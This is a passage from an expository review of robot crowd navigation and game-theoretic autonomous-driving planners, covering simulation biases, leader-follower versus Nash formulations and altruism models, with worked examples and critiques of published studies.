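*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) compared a conventional planner with a learned one in a simulated corridor, supermarket and airport. The robot froze in 65% to 84% of runs with the conventional planner and in 5% to 17% with the learned one. With the learned planner, however, it usually lost track of its position on the map, so it reached its goal in at most 24% of runs. Adding a way to recover its position raised the success rate to between 61% and 68%. Fan and colleagues also sent a robot through a canteen at mealtime,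 but gave no success rate.

What a policy learns depends on the reward and on how the simulated people behave. Zhou and colleagues describe a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 0.25 for a collision and a smaller penalty for coming within 20 centimetres of someone. Making a person take a detour carries no penalty. If simulated people always step aside in time, a policy trained with this reward can learn that heading straight at them is the quickest safe route.

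In the merge game, for example, a learning robot will soon go every time if the other side always yields. But going is the better choice only when the other side yields at least 85% of the time, and a robot trained only with people who always yielded has never encountered someone who didn't.

Testing the policy in the same simulator won't reveal the problem, because the simulated people give way for the same reason they did in training. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) trains a policy among social-force pedestrians. It argues that random destinations and natural walking animations guarantee that the simulated interactions "closely mirror actual real-world scenarios". Neither is evidence that a real person would step aside for the robot.

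The choice of simulated people can also affect which navigation method ranks highest. *PopNavShift* (2026) tested methods on simulated populations with different behaviour and found that changing the pedestrian motion model changed the ranking of some methods. Its populations are synthetic too, so it can show that a ranking depends on the pedestrian model, but not which ranking would hold on a real street.

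### Making the robot invisible

One remedy is to hide the robot from the simulated people. They still avoid one another but walk as if the robot weren't there, so its policy can't learn to rely on them making way.

Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026) call this "ghost mode" in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*. Because the robot is invisible, people sometimes walk into it while it is standing still. The researchers therefore set a penalty of 50 for driving into someone ahead and only 3.5 for contact the robot could hardly have avoided. They also rewarded the robot for stopping when a person was less than 1.5 metres in front of it.

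They made the robot visible again for testing. The learned policy reached its goal in 95.1% of runs, compared with 77.7% for a conventional planner, which ran out of time in a fifth of its attempts. But the simulated people in these tests were helping to avoid collisions. Testing with the robot still invisible would have shown how much of the 95.1% depended on their help.

The same study shows why counting a robot's stops can be a misleading measure of politeness. The conventional planner stopped in 64.5% of the moments when it should have yielded, and the learned policy in 32.4%. Vaglio and colleagues suspect that some of the conventional planner's apparent yielding was freezing.

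Making the robot invisible during training guards against pushing through people, but it also gives the robot no practice at the give and take that gets people through a busy doorway. In a crowd with no free space, a robot that has learned never to expect people to cooperate has the same problem as Trautman's noncooperative planner.

Robots can also be trained around recorded walkers. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) compared policies trained with different kinds of pedestrians in the same scenes, which were taken from online videos. The success rate was 58.1% after training with social-force pedestrians, 70.0% with pedestrians controlled by a neural network that forecast people's motion, and 81.2% with replays of the people's actual movements. Replayed people can't react to the robot, so it is effectively invisible to them too, but they slow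 down and make room for one another realistically.

The pedestrians in the benchmark followed social forces, so the policy trained on that kind of pedestrian should have had an advantage, but it gave the worst results. That is good evidence for using real motion in training, but it doesn't show how any of the three policies would do among real people.

### Trials with real pedestrians

Recent real-world trials have mostly shown that learned policies can work, without measuring how often. Vaglio and colleagues put their policy on a small wheeled robot without further training and had five or six people walk around it indoors. They report that it succeeded in several experiments, usually steering around people early and stopping only when someone blocked all the space. They don't say how many runs or collisions there were.

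In *NavIsaacLab* (2026), a robot with a policy trained entirely in simulation drove from outdoors into a teaching building, along a busy corridor, and in a loop through a crowded lobby. The paper describes individual encounters, such as the robot dealing with two approaching pedestrians and an obstacle at once. A single good encounter isn't enough to tell whether the robot found its own way around people or they avoided it.

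*Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning methods, cautions that successful transfers from simulation often rely on simplified crowds and hand-tuned variation in the training conditions. Even a pushy policy could have a high success rate in a trial, because people prevent collisions by jumping out of the robot's way. Reporting the avoidance score from the experiment in Toulouse and Michigan alongside a learned policy's success rate would show whether the robot was steering around people or relying on them to move.

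## How does a robot plan through another driver's reaction?

SICNav predicts each person's response with ORCA, a fixed rule for avoiding collisions. Drivers also care about their speed and lane, and these preferences affect whether they brake for a car that cuts in. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) introduced a planner that calculates a driver's response from such preferences. The robot car then chooses the motion whose expected response best serves its driving objective.

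### The case against treating drivers as obstacles

Sadigh and colleagues argue that treating other drivers as moving obstacles makes automated cars "defensive and opaque". Dragan's *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) mentions cars that never get to merge on a highway, or that get stuck at a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and then take turns. A waiting car also gives other drivers little idea of what it will do next. A human driver might edge towards the next lane to see whether anyone makes room, or wave someone else through.

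The forecasts behind this caution leave out such exchanges. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), a dissertation that derives the planner in full, describes the usual ones. They assume that, regardless of what other cars do, a driver will keep the same velocity, follow one of a few known paths, or move unpredictably within fixed limits.

This argument rests on familiar examples and doesn't establish how often automated cars get stuck. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges that the caution also has a benefit, describing the obstacle approach as "physically safe". A robot that plans to stay out of a driver's way doesn't rely on the driver noticing it, as it would if it planned on the driver braking.

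### From a game to a best response

At each time step, the robot and the driver each choose a steering angle and an acceleration, which together determine the next state. Each one's reward depends on what the other does, so each could try to influence the other. The robot might edge forward to make the driver yield, while the driver speeds up to discourage the robot.

Sadigh treats this as a game but gives several reasons for not solving it in full. Solving it takes too much computation even when the players have only a limited set of actions, and people don't solve games while driving. There may also be several Nash equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The merge game has two equilibria in which each side makes a definite choice: the robot goes and the driver waits, or the driver goes and the robot waits. Even after calculating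 both, the robot wouldn't know which one the driver had in mind.

The planner makes the problem manageable with four simplifications:

- It considers one robot car and one human driver.
- It uses receding-horizon planning and looks only a short way ahead.
- It learns the driver's reward beforehand and keeps it fixed while driving.
- It assumes that the driver responds to the robot's plan without trying to change it.

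Write *x* for the current state, *r* for the robot's planned controls and *h* for the driver's. If *R* is the driver's total reward over the planning horizon, the driver's best response is

*h*(*r*) = the *h* that maximises *R*(*x*, *r*, *h*)

With *V* as the robot's own total reward, the robot's problem is then

maximise over *r*: *V*(*x*, *r*, *h*(*r*))

This is a Stackelberg game, in which the robot commits first and the driver responds. The interaction-aware robot reasons the same way in the merge game, but here the choices are continuous steering and acceleration instead of "go" and "wait".

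Sadigh starts with a driver who guesses the robot's next moves from its motion so far, then sets that guess equal to the robot's actual plan, so the modeled driver knows more than a real one could. Sadigh justifies this by arguing that people can extrapolate well enough over such a short horizon. That is plausible for a car already drifting across a lane marking, but less so for one that is about to start. Sadigh also accepts that the model would fail with an adversarial driver. Other planners drop the assumption that the robot leads.

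### A driver the robot partly controls

Sadigh and colleagues describe the two cars as an underactuated system, meaning that the controller can't move some of its parts directly. Someone balancing a broom on their palm moves only their hand, but by doing so they also control the broom. Similarly, the robot controls only its own steering and acceleration, which affect the driver's. The broom follows fixed physical laws, but the driver's motion comes from an optimisation that the planner has to solve again for every plan it considers.

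The idea developed from work on cooperation. Dragan describes an online experiment in which 234 people each worked with a robot avatar to visit a set of points as quickly as possible. The robot assumed its partner would follow the best joint plan. People often didn't, but teams finished significantly faster when the robot recalculated the joint plan after each of the person's moves than when it kept to its original plan.

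In a later study, a robot handed people objects to put away. People tended to take an object in whatever way was comfortable at that moment, even if they would later have to twist their arm to set it down. The robot could influence which grip they preferred by how it held the object, so it planned its hold to make the most comfortable grip at the handover also a good one for putting the object away.

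In the handover, the robot's reward was the person's comfort. A robot car and a human driver competing for a gap have different rewards, so the same calculation can produce a plan that benefits the robot but leaves the driver worse off. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) keeps the best-response model and adds a penalty for inconveniencing the driver.

### Learning what the driver wants

The planner needs a formula for the driver's reward. Sadigh uses a weighted sum of five features, which cover:

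- distance from the edges of the road
- distance from the middle of the lane
- speed compared with the speed limit
- heading relative to the road
- closeness to the robot car, with a penalty region that is longest along the robot's direction of travel

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the driver's reward weights from recorded driving, treating the driver as noisily rational. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes such planners as generally assuming that the robot either has the human's reward function or can learn it from earlier data.

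The earlier data came from one person driving in a simulator among automated cars on precomputed routes. Because those cars couldn't react, the recordings show how the person adapted to fixed plans. They couldn't show how the person might try to influence a car that did react, and the best-response assumption rules out such attempts.

The planner also considers only the driver's most probable response, although the learning method models a noisily rational driver, who brakes with some probability. In the merge game, such a planner would go even if the driver yielded only 75% of the time, even though waiting would be better for the robot at that rate. Sadigh lists planning with the whole distribution of responses as a next step.

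### Differentiating through the driver's choice

The robot could try many plans and calculate the driver's response to each, but there are far too many combinations of steering and acceleration for that. The planner starts with one plan and works out how its reward would change if it altered each control slightly. By the chain rule,

d*V*/d*r* = ∂*V*/∂*r* + (∂*V*/∂*h*) · (d*h*/d*r*)

The first term is the direct effect of the change on the robot's reward. The second is the indirect effect through the driver's reaction, which a predict-then-plan robot leaves out.

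The difficult part is d*h*/d*r*, the change in the driver's best response, since there is no ready formula for *h*(*r*). The planner uses the fact that, at the driver's optimum, a small change in *h* makes no difference to the driver's reward:

∂*R*/∂*h* = 0

This must remain true as *r* changes and the driver adjusts. Differentiating it with respect to *r* gives

(∂²*R*/∂*h*²) · (d*h*/d*r*) + ∂²*R*/∂*h*∂*r* = 0

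and therefore

d*h*/d*r* = −(∂²*R*/∂*h*²)⁻¹ · (∂²*R*/∂*h*∂*r*)

The last factor is how much the robot's move changes the driver's incentive to act differently. The inverse shrinks this effect when the driver's reward falls sharply away from its peak, so a driver who loses a lot by departing from their preferred motion will adjust only a little.

A small example has one number for each side. Suppose the two cars are sharing a gap one unit long, where *r* is the length the robot takes and *h* is the length the driver takes. The driver's reward is

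*R* = −(*h* − 1)² − (*h* + *r* − 1)²

The first term is the driver's wish to have the whole gap. The second penalises a mismatch between the gap and the total length the cars take, so when they take more than one unit it measures how far they cut into each other's safety margin. Setting the derivative to zero gives

−2(*h* − 1) − 2(*h* + *r* − 1) = 0, so *h* = 1 − *r*/2

Each unit the robot takes makes the driver give up half a unit. The general formula gives the same result. The second derivatives are −4 and −2, so d*h*/d*r* = −(−2)/(−4) = −½.

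The robot has a matching reward, *V* = −(*r* − 1)² − (*h* + *r* − 1)². If it forecasts that the driver will take the whole gap whatever the robot does, its best choice is *r* = 0.5. An interaction-aware robot substitutes the driver's response, *h* = 1 − *r*/2, into *V* and chooses *r* = 0.8, expecting the driver to respond with *h* = 0.6. Compared with choosing *r* = 0.5, this leaves the robot better off and lowers the driver's reward from −0.125 to −0.32.

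The plan depends on the weights in the driver's reward. If this driver cares nine times as much about having the gap as the robot assumed, the best response becomes *h* = 1 − *r*/10. The robot still takes 0.8, but the driver falls back only to 0.92. The cars then cut into the safety margin by 0.72 instead of the planned 0.4, and the robot would have done better taking 0.5.

In the full planner, *r* and *h* contain a steering and an acceleration value for every time step, so the second derivatives are matrices. The planner solves the driver's problem for the current plan, calculates the derivative and passes it to L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that repeatedly improves the plan. Sadigh reports that the planner runs in close to real time.

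The method finds a plan that is better than similar plans but may not be the best overall. The derivative also describes only small adjustments by the driver. A driver deciding whether to pass in front of the robot or behind it may switch abruptly from one to the other, and the derivative at the current response doesn't predict that switch.

### Manoeuvres that no one programmed

Sadigh and colleagues tested the planner in three situations. They rewarded the robot for making progress and avoiding collisions, then added a reward term for something they wanted the driver to do. They didn't specify how the robot should bring it about.

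In the first, the two cars were in separate lanes on a highway. The added term penalised the square of the driver's speed. The robot moved into the lane just ahead of the driver, because the model predicted that the driver would brake to avoid being close behind it.

In the second, the robot was ahead of the driver in the same lane, and the added term rewarded it for getting the driver to move left or, in another version, right. The robot straddled two lanes, leaving the third as the driver's best option.

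In the third case, the robot was at an intersection and got a higher reward if the driver went first, so it backed up slightly. The driver's reward is lower near the robot, especially along the robot's direction of travel. Backing up moved this low-reward region away from the driver's path and made it safer for the driver to cross.

Dragan describes the backing up as effectively a signal to the driver. In the model, however, the driver already knows the robot's plan, so backing up signals nothing and only gives the driver more room to carry out their own plan. A person watching might read the movement as an invitation, or might only see that the way was clear.

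The researchers chose the effects in advance, and the optimisation produced the manoeuvres. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) makes this point about the speed penalty, and argues that a reward for the car's own goals is more intuitive. Sadigh and colleagues also report that the robot merges ahead of a driver when its only aim is to reach its goal faster. A poster on the work by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues contrasts this with a car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle and merges behind.

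*Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* identifies another problem with rewards of this kind. If the reward covers only the robot's own progress and avoiding a crash, the driver's response matters only when a crash is possible. The modelled driver is so averse to crashing that they always get out of the way, so the robot can take whichever path is best for its own progress and leave the driver to avoid the collision.

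### The simulator study

To test whether real people would respond as planned, the researchers recruited ten licensed drivers, eight men and two women, each with at least two years' experience. The drivers used a steering wheel and pedals to control a simulated car, viewing the road from above. The robot had only its basic reward in the control condition, and the experimental conditions added the term for influencing the driver.

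| Situation | What the robot did | Drivers' response compared with the control condition | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Merged ahead | Squared speed was lower | F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Three lanes | Blocked two lanes | Drivers moved further left or right, as intended | F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Intersection | Backed up | More drivers crossed first | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

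In all three situations, the robot changed drivers' behaviour in the direction it had planned. The p-values were very small, so chance is unlikely to explain the changes in these drivers. But the tests use many observations of the same ten people, so they are much weaker evidence about drivers in general.

The participants didn't drive exactly as the robot's model predicted. Sadigh plotted their driving alongside that of a simulated driver who followed the model perfectly. On the highway, participants kept speeding up in the control condition and braked when the robot cut in, but their speeds didn't follow the simulated driver's. The robot had predicted the direction of the response better than its details. That was enough for the study, since any slowing counted towards the goal, but a robot car entering a tight gap also needs to predict how soon and how hard the driver will brake.

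The study didn't compare the two planning methods. In Sadigh's dissertation, its conditions differ in the robot's reward, which encouraged the robot to affect the driver in one condition but not in the other. Dragan instead summarises the study as showing that the robot earned more reward than in a baseline that treated the person as an obstacle. The results show that a robot can deliberately influence drivers with this model, but not that it would merge sooner or more safely than a good predict-then-plan robot with the same goal. The study's hypothesis was also about what drivers did, so the results can't establish that the robot had become less opaque to them.

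### From the simulator to the road

Participants drove in a simulator, so they could let the robot get very close without risking injury. A driver on a real highway might brake harder when a car cuts in, or swerve into another lane. Participants also saw the road from above, which showed them the robot's position more clearly than a windscreen and mirrors would. This made it easier to satisfy the assumption that they could anticipate the robot's plan.

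Sadigh names the simple simulator as a limitation and says that a car on the road would need a longer planning horizon and more emphasis on safety. The restriction to one human driver is a larger limitation. When several drivers react to one another as well as to the robot, it isn't clear how to formulate the planning problem, let alone solve it. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) extends the approach to whole lanes of traffic, but each automated car still considers its influence on only one driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed.

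Sadigh notes that some drivers are more defensive than the learned model predicts, while others are more aggressive and wouldn't brake for a merging car. A follow-up planner lets the robot probe drivers to find out which kind they are.

Even a fairly small error in the driver model can make the robot's plan unsafe. Elsewhere in the dissertation, Sadigh searched for the most dangerous behaviour by a driver whose reward stayed within a set distance of the learned one. In a simulated lane change, the robot met its safety requirement until the difference reached 0.11. At a simulated intersection, a difference of 0.025 led to a violation, and 0.05 led to a collision. After asking a person to compare 100 pairs of trajectories, Sadigh chose 0.1 as a reasonable bound on the model's error, which is four times the difference that led to a violation at the intersection.

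*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh's later overview of this line of work, describes the resulting driving as more assertive, more efficient and "in many settings safer". The simulator study supports the claim that the driving is more assertive. A claim about safety needs a driver model that is accurate outside the simulator, and Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink point out that researchers rarely check this for the driver models in interaction-aware controllers. They propose validating the models on recordings of natural driving. These could show how hard and how soon people brake when another human driver cuts in, though people may react differently to a car with no driver.

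## Does it matter who is assumed to move first?

The leader-follower planner from 2016 assumes that the robot commits to a plan and the driver responds. But a driver heading for the same gap may expect the robot to respond instead. In the merge game, the order of moves can decide who gets the gap and whether the cars crash, even when the payoffs are the same.

### Solving the merge game three ways

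If the robot and the driver choose at the same time, the merge game has two pure Nash equilibria, in which each side makes a definite choice. In both, whoever goes gets 3 and whoever waits gets 1.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random. It is stable only if going and waiting have the same average payoff. If the driver goes with probability *q*, the robot earns 3(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 3 − 13*q* on average by going and *q* by waiting. These are equal when *q* = 3/14, or about 21%. The payoffs are symmetric, so the robot also goes with probability 3/14. They collide in (3/14)² = 4.6% of encounters and both wait in 62%. Each side earns 0.21 on average, less than the 1 it would get by always letting the other go first.

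In the Stackelberg version, a robot that leads expects the driver to yield, so it goes and earns 3. A driver who leads reasons the same way and also goes. The result depends on whether the two agree about their roles:

| Robot acts as | Driver acts as | Result | Robot's payoff | Driver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Follower | Robot goes, driver waits | 3 | 1 |
| Follower | Leader | Robot waits, driver goes | 1 | 3 |
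| Leader | Leader | Both go | −10 | −10 |
| Follower | Follower | Both wait | 0 | 0 |

### Choosing a version of the game

The Stackelberg version is comparatively easy to compute and usually gives the robot a single answer. It fits cases where one side has visibly committed, such as a car already halfway across the lane marking. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) recommends it when it is clear who commits first, and recommends Nash equilibrium for merges, unprotected turns and roundabouts. Researchers don't divide the cases this clearly. Lin and Tian report frequent use of Stackelberg games for merging from a slip road, and describe roundabouts as a natural setting for them.

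Li, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Game-Theoretic Planning with Prediction Heuristic for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving*, argue that one vehicle nearly always has right of way, so the planner can make that vehicle the leader. But in their own formulation, they treat the robot as the leader. A robot joining from a slip road usually has to give way, so their rule would make the human driver the leader and the robot would wait.

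A leader also needs followers who know its strategy. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) studies followers who have to infer the strategy from past encounters. A randomised strategy is harder to infer and may give the leader a lower payoff than the standard theory predicts, so the paper's method penalises randomness. This penalty doesn't reduce the robot's payoff in the merge game, because its best commitment is to go every time.

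Nash equilibrium gives neither side the first move, but it doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. One way to find an equilibrium is iterated best response, where each side in turn replans against the other's latest plan until neither plan changes. In the merge game, the robot settles on waiting if it first guesses that the driver will go, and on going if it first guesses that the driver will wait.

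Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, simulated two model cars approaching a crossing, each choosing its acceleration with a Nash controller. When both started from rest in the same situation, both yielded, which avoided a collision but didn't settle who would go first. Giving one car a starting speed of 0.4 metres per second settled the order. Both cars may have yielded because the published algorithm keeps the first of any equally good pairs of actions it finds, so two identical cars would break a tie the same way.

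A third approach, level-*k* reasoning, assumes that people reason only a few steps deep about what others will do. *Quantum game models for interaction-aware decision-making in automated driving* (2025) defines a level-*k* player as one who chooses the best action on the assumption that everyone else is at level *k* − 1. Suppose a level-0 driver in the merge game keeps going. A level-1 player then waits, a level-2 player goes and a level-3 player waits. The predict-then-plan robot that forecasts a steady speed is a level-1 player. This approach gives a definite answer without finding an equilibrium, but the robot has to guess the driver's level, because two level-1 players both wait and two level-2 players crash.

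No single version fits recorded traffic either. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, extracted 11,879 encounters between vehicles from six datasets and measured when each vehicle's speed first departed from what its route required. In merges, both vehicles changed speed within 0.4 seconds of each other in 44% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset, and one clearly changed before the other in 34% to 48%. Across all types of encounter, when there was a clear order, it was stable at least 80% of the time.

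These figures support using both simultaneous and leader-follower models, but changing speed first isn't the same as leading. Li, Nie and colleagues also checked whether the second vehicle made a new speed change after the first vehicle did. In the cases they could assess, they found one only 41% of the time on average; in the rest, the second vehicle was already changing speed. About 64% of these responses came within 0.4 seconds, so some of the apparently simultaneous changes may have been quick reactions. The researchers caution that timing alone isn't enough to tell how drivers decide.

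### Fixed plans and feedback

Each driver makes one decision in the merge game, but a real merge takes several seconds, and both drivers can change their minds during it. In an open-loop game, each player chooses a whole sequence of actions at the start. In a feedback game, each player chooses a rule that gives an action for every state the game might reach.

Suppose the merge has two stages. First, the robot starts to drift towards the gap, and the driver either slows or keeps going. The robot then either completes the merge or pulls back. In an open-loop game where the robot leads, its plan is to drift and then complete the merge. The driver treats this plan as fixed, so slowing is worth 1 to the driver and keeping going is worth −10. The driver slows, and the robot gets 3.

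In the feedback version, the robot chooses again at the second stage. If the driver has kept going, the robot gets −10 for completing the merge and 1 for pulling back, so it pulls back. Its original plan was therefore a threat it had no reason to carry out. A driver who expects the robot to pull back will keep going, because that gets them 3 and slowing gets them only 1.

If the robot has moved so far across that it can no longer pull back, the driver slows in the feedback game too. Commitment in a feedback game therefore comes from the cars' positions and speeds, which the driver can see, whereas an open-loop leader's advantage comes from a plan that the driver may know nothing about.

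Replanning doesn't remove this difference. A receding-horizon robot may solve an open-loop game ten times a second, but each solution still assumes that nobody will reconsider during the period it covers.

### A long game to guide a short plan

Solving a feedback game means working backwards from the end and calculating the best action in every possible state. This soon becomes impractical. Two cars with realistic steering have eight state variables between them, and dividing each into 20 values gives 25.6 billion combinations.

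*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) splits the problem into a long game with simple car models and a short plan with realistic ones. The long game covers five seconds in half-second steps. One version describes the situation with three numbers: the distance between the cars along the road, their relative speed and the robot's sideways position. This gives 73,831 grid points. A second version adds the driver's sideways position.

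At each step of the long game, the robot chooses an action and the driver responds after seeing it. The robot is still the leader, but the driver needs to know only its current action, not what it will do seconds later. The driver is noisily rational, so the calculation averages over possible responses instead of assuming the best one. Working backwards gives each state a value, the reward the robot can expect from there on.

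The short planner looks half a second ahead with a realistic model of steering. It chooses *r* to

maximise over *r*: reward over the next half-second + value of the state at the end

Fisac and colleagues computed the values in advance and stored them in a table, so the short-horizon planner could look them up while the robot was driving. The robot uses them to determine whether a small movement now will put it in a strong position for the rest of the encounter.

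They tested the planner on a simulated two-lane highway with a simulated driver. The robot's reward favoured being in the left lane, going slightly faster than the driver, and being ahead of the driver. When the robot started ahead in the right lane, the short planner alone merged slowly and the combined planner merged quickly. When the robot started behind in the right lane, the short planner overtook but never merged, while the combined planner did both.

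In the third test, the robot started behind the driver in the left lane. With the short planner, it accelerated, then braked and stayed behind. With the combined planner and the simpler long game, it moved right, reached 39.9 metres per second (144 km/h) and merged back in front. With the more detailed long game, it first followed closely to press the driver to move over, and overtook on the right only if that failed.

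The long game changes both how far ahead the robot plans and what it assumes the driver knows. To separate the two effects, Fisac and colleagues extended the short planner to two seconds and started its search from several different manoeuvres, but it still failed to overtake. When the driver held a steady 24 metres per second, the robot braked sharply to avoid a collision, because it had kept predicting that the driver would speed up out of its way. This is good evidence that the open-loop assumption contributed to the failure, but the test doesn't fully separate the two effects, since the long game planned five seconds ahead and the extended planner only two.

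Fisac and colleagues also tested the 2016 planner's derivative of the driver's response, the d*h*/d*r* term, which they normally left out. When they included it, the robot tried to merge before it had finished overtaking and hit the other car. The long-horizon game didn't prevent this, because the short-horizon planner again relied on the driver to make way in advance.

Whether the robot overtook also depended on β, which measures how reliably the driver chooses the better action. It overtook at β = 1 and stayed behind when β was below 0.3. All these results come from simulated drivers in a few chosen situations, and the researchers defined success as getting in front. The results show that the assumptions change the robot's driving, but not that people would respond safely.

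### Solving feedback games without a grid

A grid becomes impractical with more than two cars. *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (2019) avoids one by solving a series of easier games. In a linear-quadratic game, each state is a weighted sum of the previous state and the players' actions, and each cost is a quadratic function. Efficient methods exist for solving such games. The iterative method works as follows:

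1. Start with a rule for each player and simulate the trajectories that result.
2. Near those trajectories, replace the real motion with a linear approximation and the real costs with quadratic ones.
3. Solve this simpler game, which gives each player a new feedback rule.
4. Move the old rules towards the new ones, and repeat until they stop changing.

The gap-sharing example used earlier is a one-step game of this kind, so it needs no approximation. The robot's best share is *r* = 1 − *h*/2 and the driver's is *h* = 1 − *r*/2. Both hold only when each takes two-thirds of the gap, which is the Nash equilibrium and gives each a reward of −0.22. When the robot led, it took 0.8 of the gap and got a reward of −0.20, while the driver got a reward of −0.32. If both act as leader, each takes 0.8 and gets a reward of −0.40. Disagreeing about roles does less damage here than in the merge game, because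 the cars can adjust their shares by any amount.

*An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics* (2019) reports that the computing time of such methods grows linearly with the length of the plan and with the cube of both the number of players and the number of state variables. Doubling the number of players therefore multiplies the computing time by about eight, and the positions and speeds of the added players increase it further. Solving the exact equations would take exponential time and memory. The original method ran in real time in several three-player examples.

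The method is fast, but it may not converge. When it does, it finds a local equilibrium, in which no player can gain by making a small change alone. In a merge, "robot first" and "driver first" can both be local equilibria, and which one the method finds can depend on the starting rules. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) credits the method with making feedback Nash strategies fast enough for driving, but lists choosing between equilibria as a further problem.

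### When both sides think they lead

Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020), in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, studied what happens when the assumption about the leader is wrong. They define conflict as a disagreement over who leads that takes the two sides to different pure equilibria. In their example, which is close to the merge game, one car wants to change lanes ahead of another that would prefer not to yield.

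They simulated this lane change from different starting positions, with the two cars up to 6.9 metres out of line, and scored a failed run as 10 seconds. When the cars agreed on who led, they finished in an average of 6.25 seconds with the lane-changer ahead and 4.87 seconds with it behind. The average was 9.89 seconds when both acted as leader and 10 when both acted as follower, so nearly every run with a disagreement failed. Even when the cars agreed, a car that tried to merge ahead of one already in front could collide with it.

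A disagreement need not end this badly if the cars can revise their decisions. When Kataria and colleagues made both simulated cars leaders, one yielded anyway. Their controller recalculates its action at every step, and a leader gives way once the predicted collision penalty is high enough. The cars in the lane-change study replanned their paths but kept aiming for the outcome they had first chosen.

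Geary and colleagues propose reducing conflict by having each driver care about the other's reward. If α₁ is the robot's altruism, between 0 and 1, its adjusted reward is

*R*₁* = (1 − α₁)*R*₁ + α₁*R*₂

In the merge game, going first is then worth 3 − 2α₁ to the robot and going second is worth 1 + 2α₁, so the robot prefers to go first if α₁ is below 0.5. The same threshold applies to the driver's altruism, α₂. Conflict remains whenever both values are below 0.5 or both are above it, which is half of all possible pairs. Geary and colleagues call this fraction the area of conflict.

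Augmented altruism also takes account of the other side's altruism. In place of the driver's plain reward *R*₂, the robot uses the driver's adjusted reward, which itself depends on the robot's. Solving the two equations together gives

*R*₁* = [(1 − α₁)*R*₁ + α₁(1 − α₂)*R*₂] / (1 − α₁α₂)

This reduces the area of conflict to 0.39 in their lane-change game, and the merge game gives the same figure.

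The area of conflict counts a crash and a stand-off equally, so a lower figure doesn't necessarily mean safer driving. If both sides act as leader in the merge game, plain altruism makes them both go for 25% of the possible pairs of altruism levels and both wait for another 25%. Augmented altruism never makes them both wait, but it makes them both go for 39%. When α₁ = α₂ = 0.6, for instance, plain altruism produces a stand-off and augmented altruism a crash. If both sides act as follower, augmented altruism is an improvement because the remaining conflicts are all stand-offs. The area of conflict also treats all levels of altruism as equally common and assumes that each side knows the other's.

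### How people chose when told about the other car

Geary and colleagues then asked whether people decide this way. Eleven participants used a keyboard to drive a simulated car beside an automated one, producing more than 1,400 trajectories. Before each run, the researchers told them to drive "considerately" or "as if in a rush". Considerate participants consistently let the automated car go first, and those in a rush went ahead of it when it was passive. When both cars drove selfishly, they crashed. This shows that people can drive more or less altruistically when told to, but it is weak evidence of how altruistic they are on the road.

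In a second experiment, the same people changed lanes four times. Before each run, the researchers told them the automated car would be more aggressive, less aggressive, more passive or less passive than they were. The car actually drove passively every time. Participants merged behind it when they believed it was more aggressive than they were, and ahead of it when they believed it was less aggressive.

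The result contradicts models in which drivers consider only their own altruism. Geary and colleagues take it as support for augmented altruism, but a completely selfish driver in the merge game would also wait for a car that seemed certain to go and go ahead of one that seemed likely to wait. The experiment shows that people's choices depend on what they expect the robot to do, so a robot that assumes it is the leader also needs to account for whether the driver expects it to lead.

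### Inferring what the other driver expects

An observer could use a driver's motion to infer what they believe. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) models each driver as having a goal and a separate estimate of the other's goal. Each driver solves the Nash game they believe they are in and carries out their own part of the solution. The observer then searches for the goals and estimates that best explain how both cars moved.

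In a simulated lane change, both drivers wanted to end up in the same lane. The manoeuvre worked when each knew the other's goal, but they often deadlocked when each was badly wrong about it. Smaller errors sometimes led to aggressive manoeuvres. An observer who assumed that the drivers understood each other could conclude from the deadlock that both wanted to stay in their lanes, while one who allowed for mistaken beliefs could recognise the misunderstanding.

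The new method's first explanation of the deadlock was also wrong, because several combinations of goals and beliefs fitted the same motion. It identified one car's mistaken belief only when that car began to change lanes. It never fully recovered the other car's belief, because the cars had moved apart and that belief no longer affected their behavior. Khan and colleagues leave using these estimates in planning to future work.

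A robot could also learn the conventions that drivers already share. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal recommends an action to each side, and neither gains by ignoring it. In the merge game, a fair coin that decides who goes first would prevent collisions and give each side an average payoff of 2, compared with 0.21 in the mixed equilibrium. Right of way can act as such a signal. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) estimates both the payoffs and the pattern of coordination from observed play, and tests the method on games of chicken, which have the same structure as the merge game. A robot could learn from such estimates who usually goes first at a particular junction, but not whether the driver beside it will follow that custom.

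## Why are predictions conditioned on the robot's own plan too optimistic?

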